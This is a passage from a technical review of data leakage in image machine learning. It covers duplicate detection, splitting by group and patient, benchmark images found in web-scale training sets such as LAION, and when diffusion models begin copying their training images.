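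The definition of a duplicate matters more on ImageNet, where counting altered versions and slightly different views adds 269 images to the 797 pixel-identical copies. To find those 269, Kisel and colleagues took the five nearest neighbours of each image, set a loose threshold to avoid missing real duplicates, and reviewed the candidates by hand. A duplicate count is hard to interpret without knowing the definition and search method used.

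### The group split

A random split deals out images one at a time, which is how copies get onto both sides. A group split deals out whole groups:

1. Link every pair of images that the search matched, across the whole collection, before any split exists.
2. Form groups from the links. In the simplest version, any two images joined by a chain of links belong to the same group.
3. Assign each whole group at random to training, validation or test, keeping the mix of classes similar in each.
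4. Audit the result with a looser search across the split, and look at the closest pairs.

Augmentation has to come after step 3. Otherwise an altered copy can land in the test set while its original is in training.

#### Photographs of cheese

Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, started with 165,769 web photographs of cheese in 1,824 folders, each named after the search query that produced its images. A filter for pictures of packaging left 62,174. When they split each folder at random by filename, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. The model scored 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the rest. The weighted average of these scores is about 37.8%, nine points above the score on images without a copy.

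A score of 43.8% is low for images the network has already trained on, probably because the same photograph often appears under several labels. Of the 33,583 distinct photographs, 6,164 were in more than one folder, so a network that had memorised the training copy's label would often give the wrong answer.

To form groups, Leis and Ma linked two images if their MD5 codes matched, or if both their dHash and their aHash were within two bits. Comparing every pair of the 62,174 images would have taken 1.9 billion comparisons, so they cut the codes into bands and compared only images whose codes matched exactly in at least one band. With at least three bands, two codes that differ in at most two bits must match exactly in at least one, so this method need not miss any matches.

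They chose a threshold of two bits to limit chaining. If image A matches B and B matches C, all three join one group, even if A and C look nothing alike. At two bits the largest group had 131 images, the same as with exact copies alone, but at six bits it had 617. They also checked 400 links that MD5 had missed and estimated that 0.8% were wrong. The extra pairs that a threshold of four bits would have linked had a median pixel correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.9996 for the sampled pairs. A wrong link does little harm here, since it removes a photograph from the collection but does not put a copy on both sides of the split.

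Leis and Ma audited the candidate pairs that appear at four bits and found 49 nearly identical pairs with one image on each side of the split. At most 49 of the 5,317 test images (0.9%) therefore had a near-duplicate that this audit could find. Both the grouping and the audit would have missed mirrored or heavily cropped copies, because both relied on the same hashes. An audit with embeddings would have been a more independent check.

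#### Photographs of data-centre hardware

Lobandi and colleagues ran into chaining on a larger scale when they built E-Waste-Bench from 762,129 images. Their first attempt at grouping put 76,558 product photographs with white backgrounds into a single group, so they stopped grouping images through chains of matches. Their program now goes through the images with originals first and larger images before smaller ones. When it reaches an image that has no group, it makes that image the centre of a new one and adds every ungrouped image whose 64-bit perceptual hash is within 6 bits of the centre's. This gave 389,169 groups, of which 70% contain a single image and the largest contains 943.

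The leakage rate is the share of test images whose group also has a member in the training set. A random split of these images would have a leakage rate of 75%. The group split has a rate of zero by construction, which shows that the program kept groups together but not that the groups contain every near-duplicate.

Grouping images around centres instead of in chains can separate near-duplicates. Suppose image B is 6 bits from a centre A, and image C is 7 bits from A but only 1 bit from B. If B joins A's group and C does not, the two nearly identical images can end up on opposite sides of the split. Leis and Ma's method avoids this because any two images within its threshold are always in the same group, but it works only if the threshold is strict enough to keep unrelated images from forming chains.

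Lobandi and colleagues also looked for related images that the groups had missed. When they removed every training image that came from the same web page as a test image, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Leakage could have raised the earlier accuracy, for example through a second photograph of the same circuit board. The drop could also come from the smaller training set or from ordinary variation. The result rests on a single training run, and they treat differences of under about one point between such runs as too small to rank.

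### Patients, videos and sites

Two images can be closely related without being copies. A brain scan is a three-dimensional volume, and researchers often cut it into flat slices and treat each as a separate image. Neighbouring slices show the same skull and tumour, with the same scanner noise. Frames of a video are related in the same way, as are cells from one microscope slide. Duplicate detectors cannot be relied on to link such images, but a patient number or video name links them directly.

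A random split almost guarantees that such images end up in both the training and test sets. Vangala and colleagues traced part of the Nickparvar collection to a public release of 3,064 slices from 233 patients, about 13 each. If 80% of slices go to training, the chance that none of the other 12 slices from a test slice's patient are in training is 0.2 to the power of 12, or about four in a billion. They could trace only 201 test images, and 95.5% of those had another slice from the same patient in training.

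#### Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease

Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, trained networks on slices of brain scans to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. They compared splitting the slices at random with keeping all of a person's slices on the same side of the split. The table gives test accuracy for one of their three networks, a version of VGG16.

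| Dataset | People | Split by person | Split by slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS | 200 | 66.0% | 94.2% |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI | 200 | 70.1% | 95.3% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples of OASIS | 34 | 54.4% | 99.2% |
| Parkinson's, PPMI | 200 | 48.2% | 94.0% |
| Parkinson's, Versilia | 34 | 53.9% | 96.0% |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 53.4% | 95.9% |

In the last row, Yagis and colleagues gave each person a random diagnosis, so the network could learn nothing about disease. It still scored 95.9% when slices from the same person were on both sides of the split. It could only have done this by recognising something specific to each person's scan and recalling the label that went with it. This is the random-label experiment of 2016, except that here the held-out images were too similar to the training images to expose the memorisation.

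Both Parkinson's datasets gave about 50% accuracy when split by person, which is chance for two equally common groups. The 94% to 96% in the other column was therefore entirely spurious. For Alzheimer's disease, leakage raised accuracy by 45 points in the samples of 34 people and by 25 to 28 points in the sets of 200, probably because a small dataset makes it harder to diagnose new people but no harder to recognise those already seen. The Parkinson's datasets do not follow this pattern because accuracy when split by person was near chance even with 200 people. The gaps may be overstated, because the networks overfitted heavily when the data were split by person, with training accuracy often close to 100%, and Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that better regularisation might have raised those scores.

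#### Brain tumours

The effect is smaller when the task is easier without leakage. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, used the same 3,064 slices from 233 patients and trained four networks to distinguish three types of tumour. They matched the two kinds of split on the number of images and the mix of classes in every fold. They scored the networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class.

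| Network | Split by patient | Split by image | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 points (2.4 to 6.7) |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) |

ResNet50 had an error of about 6% when the data were split by patient, so leakage could add at most 6 points of accuracy, and it added 4.3. The VGG16 on the OASIS scans had an error of 34%, and leakage added 28 points. Leakage removed 70% of the errors in the first case and 83% in the second, so the relative effects are fairly close.

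A search for duplicates would not have revealed a problem with this dataset. Li and Oluwadare found no exact copies among the 3,064 slices. They compared 4.69 million pairs using thumbnails and hashes, examined 33,432 candidates in detail, and found no pair from different patients with a correlation of 0.95 or more. Splitting by image instead of by patient made the networks look better calibrated. ResNet50's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.3 points with the split by image and 3.2 points with the split by patient.

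They then tried to isolate the effect of having the same patients in the training and test sets. They fixed a set of test slices and added to the training set either other slices from the same patients or an equal number of slices from other patients with the same type of tumour. With the patients' own slices, ResNet50 scored 5.9 points higher in one fold and 0.2 higher in another, and DenseNet121 scored 4.5 and 1.9 points higher. Only the largest difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The experiment also cannot show what the networks picked up, which could be the patient's anatomy, the scanner or the position of the tumour.

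#### When removing duplicates seems to change nothing

Vangala and colleagues got a very different result on the Nickparvar collection. When they removed the 460 leaked images from the test set, the average balanced accuracy of nine networks rose by 0.9 points. They concluded that heavy contamination can leave a score unchanged. That is correct, but their result is weak evidence that the leakage had no effect, because the two scores come from different sets of test images, which may differ in difficulty, and many of the remaining images probably still had slices from the same patient in training.

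*Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, a study of hybrid quantum networks for the same kind of task, shows how misleading this comparison can be. The researchers first compared accuracy on leaked and clean test images and estimated the effect of leakage at less than 0.5 points. They later trained the same models on the same images with and without leakage in the folds, and accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower without it. For the fine-tuned networks, the drop was 3.7 to 4.0 points on images with a copy in the training set, 3.5 to 4.6 on images that shared only a patient with it, and close to zero on images with neither. The researchers call their earlier estimate wrong and attribute the error to an incomplete search for duplicates and to the leaked and clean images coming from different sources.

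#### Choosing the group

Datasets often already include the identifiers that a group split needs. *MalariaNet* describes a popular set of 27,558 images of blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the set cell by cell. *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration* keeps all ultrasound frames from one patient in a single cross-validation fold. Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022), in *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage*, warn against splitting optical scans of the eye and of breast tissue image by image, because consecutive images resemble each other in noise as well as structure.

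Good practice is still uncommon. The review *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* found that only 4 of 16 publications confirmed that they had split their data by patient. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* found that only 2 of 44 studies met all three of its criteria for credible results.

Grouping also changes how precise a score is. An accuracy of 94% on 3,064 independent images has a 95% range of ±0.8 points from sampling error. If the model always classified a patient's slices all correctly or all incorrectly, the effective sample would be 233 patients and the range about ±3 points. The actual range lies between these two. Li and Oluwadare therefore computed their ranges by resampling whole patients instead of slices, and Leis and Ma did the same with groups of photographs.

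Splitting by patient is not enough when an image's source reveals its label. The healthy scans in the Nickparvar dataset come from a different collection than the tumour scans. Vangala and colleagues trained a simple model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings, and it distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. A ResNet-50 that used the scans themselves reached 96.7%. The networks receive only resized pixels, but these can carry traces of the source, such as the framing or the range of brightness.

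Holding out a whole hospital or website tests whether a network works on images from a new source, provided that each source contains every class. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends checking for leakage by patient, visit, image, segment, site and time. The right grouping depends on where the network will be used. A network meant for new patients at one hospital needs a split by patient, and one meant for new hospitals needs a split by hospital, which usually gives a lower score.

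## Benchmark images inside web-scale training sets

A group split needs one team that controls both the training and test images. Developers who train on hundreds of millions of web images rarely have that control, because other researchers built the benchmarks, often years earlier, and took the pictures from the same websites. Most of ImageNet's validation images came from Flickr, as did the pictures in COCO, a benchmark for object detection and captioning, and OpenImages, a set of about two million labelled photographs. LAION-400M, a predecessor of LAION-5B, lists about 400 million images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A benchmark photograph could end up in that list if it was on any page in the archive, including a blog that had copied it.

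A leaked image does the most harm when its label leaks with it. Ramos and colleagues call this full leakage, and the copies inside ImageNet are an example, since every training image there has a label. In image-only leakage, the model trains on the image but not on its benchmark label. Web data fall between the two. LAION contains no ImageNet labels, but each image comes with text from its web page, and a photograph of a fox often has the word "fox" next to it.

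*Reversible Column Networks* (2022) reports about 1,200 duplicates of benchmark images, without their true labels, in its web-crawled training set. Leaving them in raised ImageNet accuracy by less than 0.1%. The paper attributes the small gain to the missing labels. However, 1,200 images are only 2.4% of the validation set, so even learning the correct label for every duplicate could add at most about 0.4 points for a network that already gets 85% right.

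### CLIP and zero-shot classification

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns a picture into an embedding, and the other turns text into an embedding of the same length. Training adjusts both networks on large batches of paired pictures and texts, so that each picture's embedding moves closer to the embedding of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch.

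The trained model can then classify pictures without any labelled examples, as OpenCLIP did with ImageNet. This is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a fox". If $f$ is the image network and $g$ the text network, the prediction for image $x$ is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\max_c \; \cos(f(x), g(t_c))$$

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.0% zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. Such a score measures how well a model handles new pictures only if few of the validation images were in its web training data. People often treat it as such a measure because the model never trains on ImageNet's labelled set.

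### How much of each benchmark is in LAION

Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M for the images of five benchmarks, using the CLIP embeddings and strict thresholds described in the previous section. The table gives the share of evaluation images with an identical or nearly identical picture in LAION.

| Benchmark | Share found in LAION-400M |
|---|---|
| OpenImages | 10.67% |
| TextCaps | 9.60% |
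| ImageNet | 4.64% |
| COCO | 4.59% |
| Flickr30k | 1.81% |

The first two figures are similar because TextCaps is a subset of OpenImages with added captions. Most matches were near-identical, and at most about 3% of any benchmark's images had an identical copy in LAION.

Other searches gave very different numbers. According to Ramos and colleagues, CLIP's developers found overlaps of up to 21.5% between their training data and the benchmarks they used, while the developers of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction trained on LAION, used perceptual hashes and estimated 1% to 5%.

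The largest disagreement concerns ImageNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for only 70 of the 50,000 validation images, whereas Ramos and colleagues found them for 2,281. Both used CLIP embeddings with what looks like the same cut-off, and their counts of validation images with near-duplicates in ImageNet's own training set are fairly close (1,336 and 1,680), so the discrepancy is specific to LAION. One possible cause is that Ramos and colleagues used embeddings published with LAION-400M, which they found did not fully match those from CLIP's official code.

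### Higher scores on leaked images

Ramos and colleagues tested whether the overlap between LAION and the ImageNet validation set matters by comparing a LAION-trained OpenCLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on the leaked validation images with its accuracy on the rest.

| Validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| With an identical or near-identical picture in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65% |
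| The rest | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random sample, as a control | 2,281 | 54.84% |

They conclude that training on the leaked images helped the model. The 14-point gap is far too large to be chance, but leakage may not be the cause. A photograph that many websites copy is likely to be a clear picture of one obvious thing, so a model might classify it easily even without having trained on it. LAION may also contain many other pictures of the same subject.

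Of the 2,281 images, 271 have an identical picture in LAION, and the model scored 60.15% on those. That implies about 68.7% on the other 2,010, which have only a near-identical picture. This gives some reason to doubt that having trained on the picture was the main cause, because the model should then have done at least as well on the identical ones. With only 271 of them, the comparison is not precise.

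Results on a second task were equally unclear. The same model had to find the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph among 31,783 captions. It ranked the right one first for 45.6% of images with an identical picture in LAION and 36.0% of images without one. When the first group also included images with a near-identical picture in LAION, the figures were 34.9% and 33.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between random samples of images.

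Leakage had little effect on the overall ImageNet score. The model scored 54.18% on all the images and 53.54% without the leaked ones, so leakage added at most 0.64 points. That limit covers only the leaked images that the search found.

### Retraining without similar images

Finding the cause requires retraining without the suspect images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this in 2023, removing far more than near-duplicates. They studied CLIP's strong results on images unlike ordinary photographs, such as ImageNet-Sketch, a set of 50,889 sketches of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Networks trained on ImageNet do badly on both. CLIP does much better, but LAION contains many sketches, some of them copies of test images. CLIP's accuracy was about 35% on test sketches with no close match in LAION, and up to 69% on those with a copy there.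 Differences in image difficulty could also explain that gap.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted a LAION image as "highly similar" to a test image if it was closer to it than any ImageNet training image is. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity $s$ between CLIP embeddings. The experiment went as follows:

1. Remove repeated and very similar pictures within LAION-400M, which leaves 199.8 million images. Add the ImageNet training images, each with the caption "a photo of a" and its class name.
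2. For each test image $t$, find the most similar ImageNet training image and note the similarity.
3. Remove every LAION image $x$ that is more similar to $t$ than that:

$$s(t, x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet training}} s(t, z)$$

4. Train a new CLIP model from scratch on what is left, and test it.

Suppose the ImageNet training image most similar to a test sketch of a violin is a photograph with a similarity of 0.6. Every LAION image whose similarity to the sketch is above 0.6 is then removed, which would include copies of the sketch and probably most other sketches of violins. Repeating this for every test image leaves training data that are no closer to the test set than ImageNet is.

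| Pruned to match ImageNet's distance from | Images removed | Accuracy, ImageNet validation | Accuracy, ImageNet-Sketch | Accuracy, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.66% | 50.21% | 72.90% |
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.62% | 49.58% | 72.74% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 68.34% | 44.78% | 69.35% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 68.71% | 46.92% | 69.48% |
| Six test sets together | 12,352,759 | 68.05% | 44.12% | 67.88% |

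Removing 8.3 million images lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches by 5.4 points, to 44.78%. Among networks trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on the validation images predicts accuracy on the sketches quite well, and a network that scores 68.34% on the validation images would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. The highly similar images therefore account for about 15% of CLIP's lead over an ImageNet-trained network, and something else in LAION accounts for the rest.

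Copies of the test sketches can explain only part of the 5.4-point drop. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 1,553 of the test sketches, or 3.1%. By the mixture formula, these could raise accuracy by at most 1.6 points, even if the model got them all right. Most of the drop must come from losing millions of other sketches of the same kinds of object, and learning from those is ordinary generalisation.

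The ImageNet validation result bears directly on the gap that Ramos and colleagues found. Removing the 377,340 training images most similar to the validation set changed accuracy by 0.04 points. In a second version of the experiment, without the added ImageNet images, accuracy was 62.12% both before and after. This suggests that leaked validation images matter little, but it can't rule out an effect of 0.6 points, because each result comes from a single training run. In the second version, pruning for ImageNet-A, a different test set, removed only 138,852 images but raised validation accuracy by 0.37 points, so differences of that size are probably noise.

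### Removing a whole style

The pruning left other sketches in the training data. For a test sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could have learned what dogs look like from photographs and what sketches look like from sketches of other things. Mayilvahanan and colleagues raised this possibility, but thought the boundaries of a style were too hard to define.

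A year later, the group (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. Natural images kept fine texture, as photographs do, while renditions had flat or simplified textures, as most drawings do. The group trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a style belonged there.

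The earlier pruning removed 12.4 million images, but the classifiers showed that at least 6.4% of the remaining 187 million, or at least 11 million, were still renditions. The researchers then built a training set of 57 million natural images and compared it with two other sets of the same size. The table gives average accuracy on five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Training set, 57 million images | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
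|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.88% | 21.98% |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 37.28% | 40.48% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.62% | 40.66% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by almost half, while accuracy on natural images hardly changed. The natural-only set also lacks the ambiguous images that a random sample contains in large numbers, but swapping in renditions alone was enough to recover the lost accuracy (middle row). Some of the test sets contained pictures in the wrong style. With those removed, the natural-only model scored 17.8% on renditions and the model trained on a random sample 39.6%.

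So CLIP does well on sketches mostly because it trained on sketches, though not mainly because it trained on copies of the test sketches. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch is still a reasonable estimate of how well CLIP will classify new sketches of the kind found on the web. It is poor evidence that CLIP can handle a style it has never trained on, though researchers had often read it that way. The models in this study trained on between 4 and 57 million images, and the relative loss of accuracy was about the same at every size. The study's researchers expect the same for larger training sets, which seems likely but would take a lot of compute to check.

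### Overlap in transfer learning

Benchmark images can also leak through pre-training. A developer who pre-trains a network on ImageNet and then fine-tunes it on CIFAR-10 may have trained on some CIFAR-10 test images in the first stage, at higher resolution and under ImageNet's labels.

*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) searched the ImageNet training set for images from twelve smaller datasets. Most of these datasets had few duplicates, but the CIFAR sets had enough to affect a comparison with networks trained from scratch. The researchers set their detector to tolerate some false matches so that it would miss very few real ones. They tested their best fine-tuned network with and without the duplicates.

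| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images also in ImageNet's training set | 137 (1.4%) | 229 (2.3%) |
| Accuracy, full test set | 98.04% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy, duplicates excluded | 98.02% | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on the duplicates | 99.27% | 95.63% |

Excluding the duplicates lowered accuracy by 0.02 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-100. By the mixture formula, the duplicates could have added at most about 0.03 and 0.3 points.

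Larger pre-training sets contain more of the benchmarks. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* found near-duplicates in JFT-300M for 5,536 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images (11%) and for about a fifth of a COCO validation set. Removing these images from the validation sets did not significantly change how the models compared. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) also reports that near-duplicates barely affected its results. For their main model, the developers removed from JFT-300M every image that matched a test image, fewer than 50,000 in total.

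These checks mostly concern networks that are later fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labelled images. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs probably matters far more than earlier training on a few thousand validation images with different labels. The checks are weaker evidence about zero-shot models, which are not fine-tuned on the benchmark.

### What developers remove

Many developers now filter their web data against a list of benchmarks before training. *PaLI* (2022), which introduced Google's WebLI collection, reports removing from it near-duplicates of images in the training, validation and test sets of 68 vision datasets. This filtering matters for later models because Tschannen and colleagues trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, which has 10 billion images, and *TIPSv2* (2026) used a filtered subset of 116 million. Meta's *DINOv2* (2023) describes removing near-duplicates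 of the test and validation images of every benchmark used in the paper.

For *Flamingo* (2022), a model that answers questions about images, DeepMind filtered benchmark images out of the paired images and texts but not out of a collection of whole web pages, which it thought unlikely to contain them. A search of 185 million pictures from those pages found 1,314 possible duplicates, of which 125 were exact. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) deliberately mixed ImageNet-1k into the much larger set of web images used to train *DINOv3* because it improved the model. DINOv3 trains without labels, so if the added data contained a duplicate of a validation image, only the image would leak, not its label.

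#### Question-and-answer data

Leakage is a bigger risk for vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about pictures. Their developers train them on many public datasets merged together, in which pictures often have questions and answers attached. A benchmark picture in this data may come with an answer close to the benchmark's correct answer.

The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from *FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025). They merged more than 200 public sources into a set of 24 million samples, then compared the images in this set and three older collections with those of 66 benchmarks. They trained a small model of 460 million weights on each of the four, with and without the matching images.

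| Training data | Images matching a benchmark | Drop in average score after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| FineVision | 1.02% | 1.6 points |
| Three older collections | 2.15% to 3.05% | 2.7 to 3.7 points |

These drops are far larger than the change in CLIP's ImageNet accuracy after pruning, although the shares of training images removed are also larger. Leaked answers may explain the drops, but the removed pictures may also have been useful training examples of the kind the benchmarks test, even where no answer had leaked. Wiedmann and colleagues caution that a match does not prove contamination. They released FineVision with the matching images still in it, along with the tools to find them, so anyone who trains on it has to filter them out.

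Papers on several models from 2025 and 2026 report checking the training data for benchmark images. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) checked its training data against 62 evaluations and removed 0.19% of the documents. Most of the matches came from benchmarks that share image sources with common training sets. *OmniMoE-VL* (2026) combines checks on image identifiers, file hashes and near-duplicates, which also caught evaluation examples that reappeared under other dataset names. *ViCo* (2026), on a model that writes code to reproduce charts, uses MD5 codes, perceptual hashes and CLIP similarity in turn. Where the records allow it, *ViCo* also drops any training figure from the same scientific paper as a test figure, which applies the idea of a group split to web data.

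#### How much the filters catch

These filters differ in strictness. ViCo's developers removed pictures with a CLIP similarity of 0.88 or more, while Ramos and colleagues required 0.95. Wiedmann and colleagues required a similarity of 0.95 on the copy-detection network SSCD, well above the 0.75 that the MONET pipeline uses, so FineVision's 1.02% is probably too low.

The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a filter that may require closer matches than its developers intended. It converts each image into a 64-bit perceptual hash, lists the positions of the 1s, and removes a training sample if its list overlaps with a benchmark image's list by more than 95%. The report says that this catches partial crops and local edits. But about half of the bits are usually 1s, and if each list has 32 positions, moving a single 1 leaves 31 shared positions out of 33, or 94%, which is below the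 threshold. Most cropped copies would change more bits than that. Even so, the method found 3,459 samples in one public dataset that matched a single benchmark, MMBench.

#### Cleaning the test set instead

Developers who cannot spare training data can remove the overlap from the benchmark instead. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), on a Vietnamese image-text model, found that 401 of the 558 test images (72%) in one captioning benchmark had near-duplicates in the model's training data. The developers kept the training data intact and removed those images from the test set. Only 157 remained, so they added 1,305 images from the benchmark's own training set, which the model had not trained on.

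Checking for overlap afterwards is also enough when very few images are affected. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) describes a copy detector that flagged 1,195 possible matches between three web datasets and 25,417 evaluation images. The researchers looked at the pairs and found that only 15 evaluation images overlapped. Removing them changed the average retrieval score of each of three models by at most 0.02 points.

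Developers can't filter training data against a benchmark that doesn't exist yet, so later users of a model may have to clean the test set themselves. They can also choose test images that were never on ordinary web pages. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found no near-duplicates in LAION-400M for any of the 18,574 images in ObjectNet, a set of photos of household objects taken specifically for the benchmark.

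## Image generators trained on few images

For an image generator, memorisation means producing a copy of a training image. Most research on it concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps to make a picture.

### Learning to remove noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that estimates the noise in an image. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training image $x$ and pick a noise level $t$ at random.
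2. Draw random noise $\varepsilon$ for every pixel and mix it into the image, giving $x_t = \alpha_t x + \sigma_t \varepsilon$. At low levels $\alpha_t$ is near 1 and $\sigma_t$ near 0, so the picture is almost intact. At the highest level almost nothing of it remains.
3. Give the network $x_t$ and $t$, and let it estimate $\varepsilon$.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise.

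To make a new picture, a program starts from pure noise and runs the network a few hundred times, removing a little of the estimated noise each time.

Estimating the noise amounts to estimating the clean image, because subtracting the noise from $x_t$ leaves the image. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, write out the estimate that gives the lowest possible training loss. For $n$ training images $x^1, \dots, x^n$ it is a weighted average of those images:

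$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, x^i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x^i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{j} \exp\!\left(-\lVert x_t - \alpha_t x^j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

The training images closest to the noisy picture get the largest weights. If there are only two, at squared distances of 4 and 6, their weights are 52% and 48% when $\sigma_t^2$ is 10, and the estimate is a blur of both. When $\sigma_t^2$ is 0.1, the nearer image has more than 99.99% of the weight. As the program removes noise, the estimate therefore settles on one training image, and the finished picture is a copy of it.

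A classifier can fit every training label and still work on new images, but a diffusion model that solved its training task perfectly could only reproduce its training set. Diffusion models make new pictures only because training stops short of the perfect solution. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) separates novelty, meaning that a generator's pictures are not copies, from fidelity, meaning that they look like the real data. People want a generator to have both, since pure noise also counts as novel and copies also have fidelity.

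### Good pictures first, copies later

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces from the CelebA dataset, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. Their main network had about 4 million weights. During each run they compared the loss on the training images with that on 2,048 held-out faces, and generated 10,000 pictures at a time to check for quality and copying.

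The experiments measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a classifier's features over the generated pictures with those over real ones. A lower FID is better. A generated picture counted as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. For example, a picture at distances 2 and 9 is a copy, but one at 6 and 9 is not. This rule misses perfect copies of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because they are equally close to both duplicates.

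The generators produced good pictures after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many images they were trained on. They began copying their training images after about 300 steps per image, so copying started later with larger training sets.

| Training images | Copying begins, at 300 steps per image | Compared with the 100,000 steps for good pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 38,000 steps | Before |
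| 1,024 | 307,000 | 3 times later |
| 8,192 | 2.5 million | 25 times later |
| 32,768 | 9.8 million | 98 times later |

By this rule, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces will at no point in training generate pictures that are both good and new. With 1,024 faces, none of the generated pictures were copies after 190,000 training steps, but 47.2% were after 1.62 million.

The loss on held-out faces matched the training loss at first, then rose while the training loss kept falling. Copies appeared some time after the two losses separated, so the held-out loss gave an earlier warning. With 32,768 training faces, the two losses were still close after 11 million steps. A run of 2 million steps took about 50 hours on two powerful graphics processors, so ordinary training on a large set would end long before copying began.

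The figure of 300 steps per image is specific to this network and these training settings. On synthetic data, both stages happened much earlier with the Adam algorithm, but copying still began at a time proportional to the number of training examples.

### Why more images delay copying

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found the same proportionality between copying time and the number of training images in larger networks, and offered an explanation. All the training images contribute to the general pattern in the data, so a network learns it at a speed that does not depend on their number. To copy, the network also has to learn a separate pull towards each training image at low noise levels. With $n$ images, each pull affects only $1/n$ of the training data, so the network learns it at a rate proportional to $1/n$ and needs a training time proportional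 to $n$ to copy.

The proof covers kernel methods, which are simpler than deep networks but behave like very wide ones under some conditions. Bonnaire and colleagues reached a similar result for a two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed. The argument is close to the one Chatterjee and Zielinski made for classifiers.

#### Steps or repetitions

The number of times the network sees each image does not seem to determine by itself when copying begins. In most of the face runs each batch held 512 images, so after 300 steps per image the network had seen each image about 154,000 times, in every set of 512 or more. To test whether this count decided when copying began, Bonnaire and colleagues put the whole training set in every batch, for sets of 128 to 512 faces. The network then saw each image once per step, but copying still began later for the larger sets. Favero and colleagues also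 found, in small networks, that copying began after about the same number of steps whether batches were small or contained the whole training set.

Marion and Wu found the opposite on CIFAR-10. With batch sizes from 16 to 128, copying began after roughly the same number of passes through the training set, so larger batches took proportionally fewer steps. In all three studies, more images delayed copying. The studies used different networks and training algorithms, and none of the experiments isolates why their batch-size results differ. A stopping time measured at one batch size may therefore be wrong at another.

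### Two models, two sets of faces

Favero and colleagues trained a network of about half a billion weights on training sets of 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images for 262,144 steps. They held out 1,024 images as a validation set and generated 32,768 pictures at regular intervals. The training and validation losses fell together and then separated, and copies of training images then became more common. By the end of training, copies made up 1% of the pictures for the largest training set and 100% for the smaller ones.

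With 16,384 images, stopping when the training and validation losses separated gave an FID of 5.4 and no copies, even though the network had about 30,000 weights per image. This is the same early stopping used for classifiers, but here it prevents copying as well as a loss of quality. A formula fitted to runs with at most 2,048 images predicted the stopping time for 16,384 images with an error of about 12%.

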